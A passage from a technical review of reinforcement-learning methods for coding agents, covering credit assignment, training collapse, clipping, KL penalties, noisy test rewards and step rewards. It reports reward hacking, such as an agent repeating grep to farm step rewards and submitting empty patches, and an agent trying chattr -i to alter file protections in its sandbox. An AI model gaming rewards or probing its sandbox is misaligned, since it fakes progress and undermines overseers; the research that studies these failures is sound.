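A single comparison like this is noisy. If the policy succeeds half the time after either action, the two results differ in half of all comparisons, and the original action gets +1 or −1 by luck. Li and colleagues show that their advantage is less noisy than the group comparison only when the two results are sufficiently correlated, which isn't guaranteed.

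The method still outperformed GRPO in their tests. After training on 3,472 repair tasks, Qwen3-14B scored 41.7 percent on SWE-bench Verified with the method and 36.4 percent with GRPO, averaged over three runs each. The replays raised the compute from 188 to 321 processor-hours, but GRPO reached only 36.7 percent when it ran for the same elapsed time on the same machine. The advantage depends on low sandbox overhead. In a smaller test, it disappeared when the researchers quadrupled the overhead of saving, restoring and replaying.

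The score for choosing turns worked better when it combined uncertainty and the type of action than when it used either alone. This suggests that edits are good places to look for differences in outcome, but the evidence is indirect because Li and colleagues set the weights by hand.

### DiDPO: comparing parts of edits

*DiDPO* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving credit to parts of an edit without extra attempts. The method, Diff-in-Diff Policy Optimization, looks for smaller diffs inside larger ones, where a *diff* is the record of what an edit added or deleted.

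The trainer collects all the diffs from a group of attempts at the same task, strips out comments and blank space, and lists continuous pieces of many sizes from each diff. It matches pieces from different diffs if their similarity, based on shared tokens and the distance between their embeddings (numerical representations of meaning), is at least 0.8. It never matches an addition with a deletion.

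This produces many overlapping candidates, from single lines that appear everywhere to long blocks that appear once. The *groupability score* ranks them:

GS = (1 − e^(−L)) · (1 − e^(−(n−1)))

L is the average length of the matching pieces and n is how many there are. The first factor is small for short pieces. The second is zero for a piece that occurs only once, because there is nothing to compare it with. As printed, the formula quickly levels off near 1, so the training runs use a scale of 8 in both factors. If this means dividing each exponent by 8, a piece of length 12 that occurs three times scores 0.17 instead of 0.86, so more common pieces can still rank above it.

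The trainer then chooses up to 64 patterns per task, one at a time, always taking the one that adds most to the total score. A piece that a chosen pattern already covers adds to the total only if the new pattern scores higher, which avoids picking near-duplicates. The pieces that match one pattern form a comparison group, and each gets a *diff-level advantage*:

A_diff = (R − mean of the group's returns) / (normalising factor)

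R is the return of the attempt the piece came from. The final advantage for the piece's tokens is the ordinary attempt-level advantage plus 1.2 times A_diff.

The scheduling library in the earlier example skips the last day of every month and gets leap years wrong. A trainer samples four attempts to fix these bugs, and in three of them the agent rewrites the loop over the days in nearly the same way. The table leaves out the discount for later turns and uses the standard deviation as the normalising factor.

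| Attempt | Loop over the days | Reward | Attempt-level advantage | 1.2 × diff-level advantage | Total for the loop's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 1 | +1.00 | +0.85 | +1.85 |
| 2 | Correct | 1 | +1.00 | +0.85 | +1.85 |
| 3 | Stops one day short | 0 | −1.00 | −1.70 | −2.70 |
| 4 | Not changed | 0 | −1.00 | none | none |

The method helps here because attempt 3 differs from the others by one small mistake, and the extra penalty falls on the lines that contain it. The rest of attempt 3 gets only the ordinary −1.

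Now suppose attempt 3 wrote the loop correctly but left out a bracket elsewhere. The rewards and groups are the same, so the correct loop gets −2.70, a heavier penalty than the −1 it would get under GRPO. The method compares final results, which don't show which part of the patch caused the failure.

The diff-level advantages in a group always add up to zero, so if the three loops are identical, the extra pushes on them largely cancel. They don't cancel exactly because each attempt has a different history. The diff-level term can therefore favour one version of a change over another, but it provides little information about whether to make the change. That information comes from the attempt-level advantages, which add up to +1 for the three attempts that changed the loop.

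### Does the variance theorem hold?

Wang and colleagues support the method with a theorem about its error. They assume that an attempt's return is the matched piece's contribution plus random noise from the rest of the attempt, that this noise averages zero, and that similar pieces make similar contributions. Under these assumptions, one source of error grows as the match gets looser, and the other shrinks in proportion to the number of pieces in the group.

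The assumption about noise doesn't fit a task that needs several correct parts. Suppose the rest of the patch is right 60 percent of the time. If the matched piece is right, the attempt passes 60 percent of the time, so the result varies a lot. If the piece is wrong, the attempt always fails, so there is no noise. The piece's contribution also depends on the rest of the patch. Once the policy gets the rest right 90 percent of the time, the same piece raises the pass rate by 90 percentage points instead of 60. Two pieces from the same attempt also share one final result, so their noise isn't independent.

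The proof has a separate gap, even if the noise is independent. A group of m pieces gives a steadier average, but the advantage is one attempt's own return minus that average, and the noise in the attempt's own return is still there. If the noise has variance σ², the difference has variance

σ² · (1 − 1/m)

which rises towards σ² as the group grows. The proof bounds only the noise in the average, so it doesn't establish that the advantage itself gets less noisy.

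The assumption that similar code makes similar contributions is also doubtful, because one character can decide whether the tests pass. The case for DiDPO therefore depends on its experiments.

### What DiDPO achieved

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 3,000 attempts by a stronger model. They then trained it using 32 attempts per task, with at most eight turns each. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

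| Benchmark | Fine-tuned only | GRPO | GiGPO | DiDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 16.0 | 23.8 | 25.1 | 31.3 |
| HumanEval | 66.2 | 70.7 | 67.0 | 72.3 |
| MBPP | 64.2 | 69.8 | 71.7 | 74.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 19.1 | 31.3 | 35.0 | 39.3 |
| LeetCode | 21.5 | 18.4 | 22.1 | 24.7 |
| USACO | 5.2 | 6.8 | 9.1 | 15.6 |
| OJBench | 3.8 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| ICPC | 4.7 | 4.7 | 2.8 | 8.5 |

DiDPO beat GRPO and GiGPO (which compares actions taken from the same state) on every benchmark. On the first five, it averaged 48.4 percent, against 44.2 for GiGPO and 42.8 for GRPO. DiDPO took about 2.3 percent more time per training step than GRPO. CodeRL+ nearly matched DiDPO on the three hardest contests, with 13.7, 7.3 and 8.5 percent. The paper gives two different sizes for several test sets (5,000 or 500 problems for APPS, for example), so it's hard to tell how much of the smaller gaps is due to chance.

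All eight benchmarks are code-generation tasks, in which the model writes a program for a stated problem rather than repairing a real repository. In a repair run like that of Cui and colleagues, with 16 attempts per task and about four edits per attempt, the method would have only about 64 edits per task to match.

The ablations, on the same 7-billion-parameter model, show which parts matter.

| Version | APPS (%) | OJBench (%) |
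|---|---|---|
| Full DiDPO | 31.3 | 8.0 |
| Without the diff-level advantage | 23.8 | 5.7 |
| Without the attempt-level advantage | 10.4 | 3.8 |
| Matching whole diffs, not parts | 25.0 | 4.4 |
| Score: length times count | 16.5 | 1.9 |
| Score: length plus count | 24.4 | 5.7 |
| A language model groups the parts | 21.5 | 1.9 |

Splitting the diffs accounts for most of the gain on APPS, since matching whole diffs did little better than GRPO. Without the attempt-level advantage, the model did worse on APPS than before reinforcement learning (16.0 percent), as expected if the diff-level term can't show which changes are worth making. Using length times count as the score gave a lower result than dropping the diff-level advantage, so a poor choice of parts can make training worse.

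In *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation*, Kumar, Kumar and Gupta (2026) run each program that fails its tests alongside a reference solution, find the first point where the two behave differently, and give the advantage only to the tokens responsible for that point. This method scored 3.1 points higher than GRPO on HumanEval and 1.5 points higher on MBPP, with 18 percent more training time. It uses more information than DiDPO does, but it needs a reference solution that can be compared step by step, which is harder to arrange for a fix spread over a large repository.

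### Training the edit by itself

If noise from dozens of other turns makes an edit hard to credit, a trainer can remove those turns. Yang and colleagues did this in 2025 with Kimi-Dev, an early example that started from Qwen2.5-72B. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model further on about 150 billion tokens, mostly from GitHub issues and code changes, and fine-tuned it on worked reasoning. The model was already good at finding the right files, so they applied reinforcement learning only to the edit. The model was given the full text of the files that an earlier version had selected, wrote the fix in a single response, and received a binary reward.

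This assigns the whole score to one response, which may still mix good and bad changes. Each iteration used ten responses to each of 1,024 problems. The trainer at first left out problems that the model had failed in all 16 attempts, then brought them back as the model improved. The model also learned to write tests that reproduce a bug, a task with its own binary reward.

Kimi-Dev solved 48.0 percent of SWE-bench Verified when it wrote one patch and one test per task, and 60.4 percent when it wrote 40 of each and used the tests to choose a patch. Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 5,016 attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet to work as an agent over many turns, and it solved 48.6 percent with one attempt per task.

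The skill carried over. After the same agent fine-tuning, Kimi-Dev solved the task by its first completed fix in 605 of 1,500 attempts, compared with 484 for the original base model. Kimi-Dev also needed about a 48th as much agent training data to match the base model's best score. These comparisons include the benefit of Kimi-Dev's extra pretraining and fine-tuning, so they don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning on edits. Yang and colleagues also did no reinforcement learning on whole agent attempts, so their results can't show whether training the edit first makes that stage more stable.

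Zhang and colleagues gave the editing to a separate model without changing the agent. The main agent describes a change in plain language, and the editor turns it into an edit. The editor can replace a specific piece of text, which is cheap but fails if the quoted text doesn't match exactly. It can also rewrite the whole file, which avoids the matching problem but costs more and is more prone to errors in long files. A similar helper reads files and returns only the relevant lines. With GPT-5 as the main agent and GPT-5-mini in both helper roles, the resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 69.9 to 72.0 percent, the share of edits without format errors rose from 93.4 to 96.9 percent, and the cost fell by 17.9 percent.

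In one study, researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B as the editor on 2,800 examples from real pull requests. The model chose the edit format and wrote the edit in one step. Its reward depended on whether the result matched the developers' version, ignoring comments and spacing. This reward is easy to compute, but it gives no credit to a correct edit written differently from theirs.

| Editor working with GPT-5 | Edits without format errors (%) | SWE-bench Verified (%) |
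|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 68.6 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained, search-and-replace only | 80.2 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained, free choice of format | 81.1 | 69.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 96.9 | 72.0 |

Most of the improvement came from training, and the choice of format added little. With the trained editor, the system only matched GPT-5 making its own edits. Edit success rose by 12.5 points, but this raised tasks solved by only 1.4 points, presumably because the main agent usually recovers from a rejected edit. Better formatting saves turns but helps little when the edit applies cleanly and the change itself is wrong.

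## Why training runs collapse

Poor credit assignment slows learning, but an update can also leave the model worse than it was before training. In a *stalled* run, the model still solves about as many tasks as it did at the start, usually because most groups are uniform and produce no gradient. In a *collapsed* run, the model has lost abilities it had, and it writes invalid commands, repeats itself or stops after a few words. A trainer can continue a stalled run with easier tasks or a finer reward, but after a collapse usually has to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model.

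On hard tasks, the reward may sit near zero whether a run has stalled or collapsed, so the reward curve doesn't always distinguish the two. Output length, the share of valid commands and a test against the starting model are better guides.

Some damage shows up only on tasks the trainer doesn't test. In separate mathematics runs, Verma trained all the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model with GRPO. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, rose from 91.7 to 93.8 percent, but its score on harder competition problems, attempted in its long-reasoning mode, fell from 45.8 to 22.2 percent. When only a small set of added weights was trained (LoRA), the competition score held steady at 46.7 percent, though that run had half as many steps.

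### How a policy narrows

In *entropy collapse*, the policy becomes almost deterministic and stops exploring. Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = − Σₐ p(a) · log p(a)

The sum runs over all tokens a, and H is zero when one token has all the probability. If the model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 85 and 15 percent, H is 0.42. If the probabilities are 99.5 and 0.5 percent, H is 0.03.

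That drop makes attempts much more alike. Suppose the model chooses between two options at 20 points in an attempt. If it picks one option 85 percent of the time at each point, two attempts will make all 20 choices the same way about 0.3 percent of the time. If it picks that option 99.5 percent of the time, they will match 82 percent of the time.

Reinforcement learning tends to lower entropy without any outside push. In a simplified update, where each token's log-probability changes in proportion to its advantage, the entropy changes by

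ΔH ≈ −η · Cov( log p, A )

Here η is the step size, A is the advantage, and the covariance is positive when the more probable tokens also have the higher advantages. A partly trained policy already gives higher probability to many of the tokens that work, so the covariance is often positive and entropy falls. Some of this fall is ordinary learning. Verma describes runs on a mixture-of-experts model in which entropy fell below the warning level while the score on held-out tasks kept rising.

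When reward is rare, the policy's narrowing can reinforce itself. GRPO weights a lone success in a group of eight 2.65 times as heavily as a success in an evenly split group, so one lucky attempt strongly shifts the policy toward everything it did, including its detours. The next attempts resemble it and each other more closely, so they get the same score more often and fewer groups provide a training signal. The updates then depend on even fewer attempts.

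Training steps can stay large even when the signal is weak. Trainers commonly use the Adam optimiser or a variant of it, as Golubev and colleagues did, and Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. If useful groups are rare throughout a run, Adam enlarges the resulting small gradients, along with the noise in them.

A collapsed policy also has trouble recovering. Once it fails every attempt, the reward provides no gradient to restore what it has lost.

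### Six runs on the same 14-billion-parameter model

Verma documents a collapse of this kind on repository tasks, and the attempts to fix it, in six runs labelled SW1 to SW6. The runs trained Qwen3-14B on about 280 SWE-bench tasks. The agent ran shell commands in a container with no network access. It still tried commands such as `chattr -i`, which changes file protections, so Verma recommends filtering commands as well as cutting off the network.

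SW1 trained all the model's weights using plain GRPO with a binary reward. It used the standard symmetric clip, with no entropy bonus and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Within 30 steps, entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 and outputs shrank to about four tokens, too short for most useful commands. The job kept running without an error.

| Run | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SW1 | Starting point: plain GRPO, binary reward | Collapse within about 30 steps |
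| SW2 | Covariance-based clipping and a KL penalty | Entropy swung up and down by shrinking amounts, and the run survived |
| SW3 | Stronger clipping and KL penalty, different learning rate | Stable entropy, falling reward |
| SW4 | Each attempt weighted equally in the loss; extra rewards for activity | First stable reward, then early overfitting |
| SW5 | About 280 to 300 tasks, constant learning rate | Collapse at steps 18 to 22 |
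| SW6 | Lower learning rate with cosine decay, stronger clipping, KL weight of 0.01, ten turns at most | Stable to step 146, but no new bugs solved |

This is one practitioner's account of single runs. Verma presents the series as one change per version but lists at least two for every version after the first, so it's unclear from the results which change worked. SW1 and SW5 both have about 280 tasks, and Verma describes SW5 as scaling up, so the runs between them presumably used fewer.

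Verma's explanation for SW1 is that the model couldn't earn a reward and retreated to a short, safe output. But the reward doesn't favour short outputs, because a four-token answer scores zero like any other failure, and a group in which every answer fails produces no gradient. The damage must have come from the few groups that contained a pass, or from noise in the scores, and the groups with uniform scores provided no gradient to reverse it.

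The learning rate may also have been too high. Verma's list of SW1 settings omits it, but according to a reference table in the same book, a rate of 10⁻⁵ collapses small models at around step 30, which is when SW1 failed. The table recommends 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ for a model of this size. Golubev and colleagues used 10⁻⁶ for their 72-billion-parameter agent, which trained for more than 100 iterations.

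### Clipping

Verma had already studied entropy in a 4-billion-parameter search agent, where it fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. With a small constant entropy bonus, entropy still collapsed, and with a large one, the model collected the bonus by writing incoherent text. No fixed bonus worked for a whole run, because the pressure towards collapse changed during training.

The next attempt raised the upper limit of the PPO clip from 1.2 to 1.28 and left the lower limit at 0.8. DAPO includes the same change, called clip-higher. The upper limit matters most for rare tokens. Raising a useful token's probability from 1 to 50 percent takes at least 22 updates with a limit of 1.2 and at least 16 with 1.28. Verma found that raising the limit only delayed the collapse. A higher limit can also make the updates less steady. When Golubev and colleagues moved to longer attempts in their second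 stage, they lowered the upper limit as part of their effort to keep training stable.

Covariance-based clipping, or Clip-Cov, goes after the tokens that contribute most to the narrowing. For each token i, the trainer computes

covᵢ = (pᵢ − p̄) · (Aᵢ − Ā)

where p̄ and Ā are the batch averages of the token probabilities and advantages. The product is large for confident tokens in successful attempts and for improbable tokens in failed ones. Training on either kind lowers entropy, because it makes likely tokens likelier or unlikely ones rarer. The trainer removes the highest-scoring tokens from the update and trains on the rest as usual. The search agent's setting removed a share of 0.0002, or about nine tokens from an attempt of 47,000.

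With Clip-Cov, the search agent's entropy swung less and less and was settling towards 0.64 at step 750. But Verma also ran a version without Clip-Cov, and its entropy stayed up while its accuracy fluctuated, so Clip-Cov was not the only thing keeping entropy up in those runs. SW2 added Clip-Cov together with a KL penalty.

### The KL penalty

A KL penalty charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the starting model. For each token position, the trainer adds β times the following quantity to the loss:

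KL = Σₐ π(a) · log( π(a) / π₀(a) )

Here π is the current policy, π₀ is the reference, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Because the penalty doesn't depend on the reward, it still pulls the policy back toward π₀ when every attempt fails.

The KL penalty discourages some changes far more than others. If the reference gives one token a probability of 85 percent and the policy moves all its probability to that token, the KL is log(1/0.85), or only 0.16. If the policy instead moves everything to a token with a reference probability of one in a million, the KL is 13.8. The penalty is therefore much better at preventing gibberish than at preventing the policy from becoming too confident in tokens that were already likely. This may be why Verma needed other fixes as well.

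### How to average the loss

SW4 changed how the trainer averages the loss over a batch. It can average over all tokens, or average within each attempt first and then over the attempts:

token average = Σᵢ Σₜ ℓᵢₜ / Σᵢ nᵢ

attempt average = (1/G) · Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) · Σₜ ℓᵢₜ

Here ℓᵢₜ is the loss on token t of attempt i, nᵢ is the number of tokens the model wrote in that attempt, and G is the number of attempts. Under the token average, an attempt of 50,000 tokens has ten times the influence of one with 5,000. Under the attempt average, the two have equal influence, so each token in the longer attempt gets a tenth of the weight of a token in the shorter one.

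If the long and short attempts both fail with the same advantage, token averaging penalises every token equally, while attempt averaging penalises each token of the long attempt a tenth as much as each token of the short one. The formulas therefore contradict Verma's argument that token averaging spreads a long wrong answer's penalty thinly. Attempt averaging does stop a few long attempts from dominating the batch, which may be what helped SW4.

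Golubev and colleagues instead averaged over tokens, as DAPO recommends, and their agent improved by 18.5 points. SW4 introduced its extra rewards at the same time, so neither case shows which average is better for coding agents.

### The learning-rate schedule

Verma blames the SW5 collapse on a constant learning rate combined with falling entropy. SW6 replaced it with *cosine decay*, which lowers the rate from its starting value η₀ along half a cosine wave:

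ηₜ = η₀ · ½ · (1 + cos(πt/T))

where t is the current step and T the last one. Halfway through, the rate is half its starting value.

SW5 collapsed by step 22, but learning-rate decay can't explain much of why SW6 survived its early steps. If SW6's schedule ended at step 146 or later, its learning rate had fallen by at most about 5 percent by step 20. Its lower starting rate, stronger penalties and stronger clipping are more likely reasons. Decay could matter more later in a run.

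### Why the stable run learned nothing

When Verma stopped SW6 at step 146, its outputs were still full length and its entropy had gradually fallen from 0.508 to 0.296. The average reward was 0.181, slightly below the 0.196 recorded at step 16. The highest rewards, about 0.37, came from the same tasks as before. Only about 5 percent of attempts passed any test. That figure presumably counts only the tests for the bug, since an untouched repository normally passes most of the others.

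SW4 added rewards for activity, such as longer outputs, more commands and the presence of a diff. These rewards gave attempts in the same group different scores, which produced a gradient, but the gradient encouraged the model to look busy. GRPO makes this worse by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If eight attempts all fail and one scores 0.25 for extra commands while the rest score 0.20, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct fix gets in a group of eight with pass/fail rewards.

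Verma lists other causes, including the small training set, the single score per attempt and the model's limited capacity. Capacity is the least convincing, because Li and colleagues reached 36.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified with the same model and plain GRPO, using about twelve times as many tasks. Despite the chapter title "Why a 14B Can't Solve Full-Repo Bugs", Verma claims only that this model, with this reward and about 280 tasks, didn't solve enough bugs to learn from.

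The limit of ten turns may also have mattered, though it isn't on the list. In Wang and Ammanabrolu's repository runs, a smaller model learned nothing with a limit of ten tool calls but improved when they raised the limits. Verma dropped outcome rewards for this task and recommends on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model guides the attempts of the model being trained.

### Learning rates in a small web agent

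Verma's series can't isolate the effect of the learning rate, but a controlled study of a different kind of agent does. In *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*, Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on MiniWoB, a set of simple web tasks such as clicking, typing and choosing from menus. The reward was binary and came at the end of each episode. They tested the fine-tuned starting model and each trained version on the same 55 episodes, drawn from 11 tasks.

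| Learning rate | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 49.1 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 52.7 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 49.1 |
| 10⁻⁵ (three runs) | 33.3 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ (two runs) | 0.0 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) | 49.1 |

The gain at the lowest rate was two episodes. Repeating that run with six random seeds gave an average of 49.7 percent. None of the 18 configurations gave a credible improvement, but the drops at the two highest rates were far larger than chance would explain.

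At 10⁻⁵, 63 percent of episodes ended in invalid output, and at 2 × 10⁻⁵, 98 percent did. Almost none ended because the agent declared success too early, so the agent wasn't gaming the reward. The collapsed models' entropy on a fixed set of test states ranged from 0.17 to 9.04, so some had settled on a single output and others produced near-random text. Watching only for falling entropy would miss the models that produced near-random text.

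The KL penalty prevented the collapse entirely, but the protected model matched the starting model's result in all 55 episodes. A warm-up followed by cosine decay also helped. At learning rates of 8 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, the agent got worse and then recovered, with no net gain. At 2 × 10⁻⁵, the schedule wasn't enough, and the two runs finished at 0 and 32.7 percent. The fixes in SW6 likewise kept the model intact without teaching it anything.

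Gan and colleagues tested whether the training could work at all by keeping the method and switching to ten tasks on which the starting model did better when it sampled its words at random than when it always took the most probable one. Training raised success on these tasks from 20 to as much as 42 percent, and five of six runs improved by 12 points or more. On the original tasks, random sampling had done worse than always taking the most probable word (32 to 38 percent against 49). GRPO learns from sampled attempts, so it had no better behaviour to copy there.

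The sixth run on the new tasks shows that a single result can be misleading. At a rate of 10⁻⁵, one seed lost 6 points and another gained 18.

How far a model's weights move from their starting values is a poor warning sign of collapse. The weights moved furthest in the run that the KL penalty had kept at its starting score. Restoring either the attention layers or the feed-forward layers (the model's two main kinds of processing layer) to their original values brought back the lost performance of the agent at 33 percent. In the agent at zero, restoring any single group of weights recovered almost nothing.

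The evidence comes from one benchmark and one model family. The sharp drop also occurred in an 8-billion-parameter model that read the pages as text, and both of its runs at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ fell to zero. With screenshots, the 4-billion-parameter model lost only about 11 points at that rate, which could be chance. The exact thresholds won't transfer to coding agents, whose attempts are far longer.

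### When the sampler and the trainer use different probabilities

Software can damage a policy even when the algorithm and its settings are sound. Golubev and colleagues upgraded vLLM, the program that generated the attempts, partway through training their 72-billion-parameter agent. The new version switched on two filters, top-k and min-p, which remove improbable tokens before the model picks one. Test scores rose at first, but performance fell after 5 to 10 iterations and recovered once the team turned the filters off.

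Their explanation is that the filters distorted the ratio of new to old token probabilities in the policy update. Suppose the model gives a token a 60 percent probability and the filter removes alternatives worth 25 percent. The sampler then picks the token 80 percent of the time. The trainer doesn't account for the filter, so it starts from a ratio of 0.60/0.60 = 1 when the correct ratio is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75, and gives the token a third too much weight. The removed tokens never appear in the training data, so training can't directly lower their probabilities if they rise. The team saw the effect appear with the filters on and disappear with them off, but didn't run a controlled comparison.

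Compressing the model so that it generates attempts faster can cause the same mismatch. Verma compared a model compressed to 4 bits per weight with the original before any training, and 18.6 percent of the probability ratios fell outside the range 0.8 to 1.2. For one token, the two versions' probabilities differed by a factor of about 825.

Asynchronous training also causes mismatch because it keeps generating attempts while the model changes, so one attempt may contain text from several versions of it. Bai and colleagues store each token's probability when the model writes it. They discard attempts from versions that are too old and ignore tokens whose current probability, divided by the stored one, falls outside a set range.

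Some teams discard any attempt that exceeds the model's context length, to reduce noise in the reward. Golubev and colleagues found that the agent was often stuck in a loop in these attempts. Discarding them removes the penalty for looping, so the agent may loop more often.

### Noise in the test results

The reward can be wrong. A flaky test gives different results for the same code, a weak test passes a bad patch, and a sandbox can fail before it grades anything. If 1 percent of incorrect attempts pass by accident, 7.7 percent of groups of eight incorrect attempts contain a false success, which GRPO rewards heavily. False successes do more harm when the policy rarely solves the task. About half the successes it learns from are false if it truly solves the task 1 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent if it truly solves the task 50 percent of the time.

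Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, measured how stable test results are by rerunning old patches. The patches were for SWE-bench Verified tasks and came from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The researchers ran each of 1,929 evaluations three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of a processor.

Only two evaluations (0.1 percent) gave mixed results on the four-processor reruns, both on the same task. The shortage of processing power changed the majority result for the same two and no others. Differences from the original records were more common:

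| Comparison | Results that differed |
|---|---|
| Among the three reruns on four processors | 2 (0.10%) |
| Reruns against the original record | 23 (1.19%) |
| Reruns in rebuilt containers | 16 (0.83%) |

Of the 23, seven followed a change to the list of required tests, and nine needed a website that the isolated sandbox couldn't reach. The other seven had no known cause and didn't recur on a second machine. On these tasks, changes in the environment caused more disagreement than random flakiness did. These patches come from a curated benchmark, however, and automatically collected training tasks may be noisier.

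Golubev and colleagues used 50 repeated runs to screen out flaky tasks, which catches most of the worst cases. A test that fails at random 5 percent of the time has a 92 percent chance of failing at least once in 50 runs, but one that fails 1 percent of the time has only a 39 percent chance and often goes undetected.

Random noise partly averages out over many attempts, but a consistent error teaches the policy something false. In a test on Go projects, Ding and colleagues graded patches without network access, using only the packages that the developers' fix needed. The developers' fix passed on all 11 tasks. Of 15 alternative patches that the benchmark had accepted, six failed because they used other package versions, and all six passed once those versions were available. The researchers chose tasks where this was likely, so the 40 percent failure rate isn't a general one. Training with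 this setup would penalise correct fixes for using different package versions from the developers' fix.

A benchmark's failure labels can also be unreliable. In the same study, 9 of 112 patches that the benchmark had marked as failures passed every rerun, for reasons the researchers didn't investigate. They also cite an OpenAI estimate that about 30 percent of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, some because their tests reject working solutions.

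### Separating infrastructure failures from wrong answers

A trainer that scores every crash as zero trains the model to avoid whatever it did before the crash. This can happen unnoticed when a reward function returns nothing and the training software records a zero, which is one of the faults Verma lists.

Ding and colleagues count a run as finished only if the container started, the tests ended without a timeout or a memory failure, and the grader could read the output. They also check each task by running the developers' patch, which must pass three times, and an empty patch, which must fail three times. Of 120 SWE-bench Pro tasks graded offline, 113 met these conditions. On four of the other seven, the test processes ran out of memory. On two, the developers' patch failed even in the setup that reproduced normal grading, and on one it failed only offline. Ding and colleagues used these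 checks for an evaluation, but the same checks would work before training.

A trainer can leave crashed attempts out of the update, as LEGO-RL does, but it isn't always clear whether the patch or the machine caused the crash. A patch that loops endlessly or uses up the memory produces the same timeout as an overloaded machine, and if that attempt is left out, the policy can't learn from a real mistake. Rerunning the patch can help separate the two cases. If it times out again on a machine where the developers' patch finishes normally, the patch probably caused the timeout and should score zero.

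## Step rewards from fixed rules and from learned judges

A single final score gives the trainer little information about each turn, so some trainers also give a *step reward* for individual turns, before the attempt's outcome is known. Step rewards can distinguish between attempts that all fail, so a policy that can't yet fix any bugs still has something to learn from. But someone has to define a good turn without knowing whether it will lead to a fix. Some trainers use fixed rules, such as rewarding every command that runs without an error. Others use a second model as a judge.

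Both approaches have the same risk. The policy maximises total reward, so if good turns are easy to produce and fixes are rare, it can get more reward by collecting step rewards than by trying to fix the bug.

### Rewards for well-formed tool calls

In *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model. They fine-tuned it on about 3,000 attempts by DeepSeek-V3, then trained it with GRPO for up to 100 steps on the same repair tasks. The agent could take up to 15 turns and had four tools: a shell, a file editor, web search and a `submit` command.

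| What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Never submits | −2 |
| Submits without changing any file | −1 |
| Submits a patch that fails the tests | 0 |
| Submits a patch that passes the tests | 10 |
| Writes a turn in the correct format | 0.1 per turn |
| Makes a tool call that runs without error | 0.1 per turn |
| Chooses the shell, editor or `submit` (web search) | 0.2 (0.1) per turn |

Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 0.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks. At that rate, the expected reward for passing the tests is 10 × 0.002, or 0.02 per attempt. One correctly formatted turn earns 0.1, five times as much, and a turn with a working shell command earns 0.4. Fifteen turns with working commands earn 6.0, which more than offsets the 2-point penalty for never submitting.

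The next table shows the total reward for five possible attempts, assuming every turn earns the full 0.4. The "gated" column applies the researchers' remedy of giving step rewards only if the agent submits a patch that changes something.

| Attempt | Outcome reward | Step rewards | Simple sum | Gated sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for 15 turns, never submits | −2 | 6.0 | 4.0 | −2.0 |
| Submits an empty patch on turn 8 | −1 | 3.2 | 2.2 | −1.0 |
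| Submits a wrong patch on turn 8 | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Submits a wrong patch on turn 15 | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Submits a correct patch on turn 8 | 10 | 3.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |

Under the simple sum, submitting ends the attempt and stops the step rewards. An agent that submits a wrong patch before turn 10 therefore earns less than one that searches until time runs out. A correct patch still earns far more than anything else, but this policy almost never produces one, so differences in reward between failed attempts shape its behaviour.

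Sun and colleagues measured how often the agent submitted, how often it changed the code before submitting, and how often it solved the task. The figures are percentages of SWE-bench Verified tasks, averaged over three random seeds.

| Training | Submitted | Changed the code | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 47.6 | 19.6 | 0.2 |
| Simple sum, 25 steps | 19.4 | 6.6 | 0.0 |
| Simple sum, 100 steps | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
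| Gated, 25 steps | 67.0 | 23.8 | 0.2 |
| Gated, 75 steps | 93.8 | 22.4 | 0.2 |
| Gated, 100 steps | 80.6 | 17.2 | 0.2 |

With the simple sum, the total reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The trained model often ran `grep`, a text search, repeatedly until it reached the turn limit. A trainer who watched only the total reward would have thought the run was going well.

### What the gate did and did not teach

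The gate sets the step rewards to zero when the outcome reward falls below a threshold. The printed formula would also withhold them from a patch that fails the tests, but the researchers' description of each threshold shows that such a patch keeps them. They tried four thresholds. With the lowest, which never withholds anything, submissions and code changes both fell to zero after 75 steps. With the highest, which gives step rewards only for a correct patch, both measures improved, but more slowly than with a threshold that required only a submission. So the step rewards sped up learning when the agent had to submit something to earn them.

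The model mainly learned to call `submit`. At step 75, it submitted in 93.8 percent of attempts but had changed the code in only 22.4 percent. About a quarter of its submissions contained a change, compared with about 41 percent before training. This isn't surprising, because the agent scores one point more for submitting an empty patch than for submitting nothing, and calling `submit` is much easier than making a valid edit. On a benchmark of 50 Linux kernel crashes, gated training raised submissions from 22 to 86 percent and code changes from 12 to 42 percent, but the model solved none of the tasks.

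The gate prevented the collapse but didn't teach the model to repair software. DeepSeek-V3 solved 16.4 percent of SWE-bench Verified with the same tools, so the tasks were within reach of other models. Training a 3-billion-parameter model that almost never sees a correct patch may be too weak a test of whether gated rewards can help.

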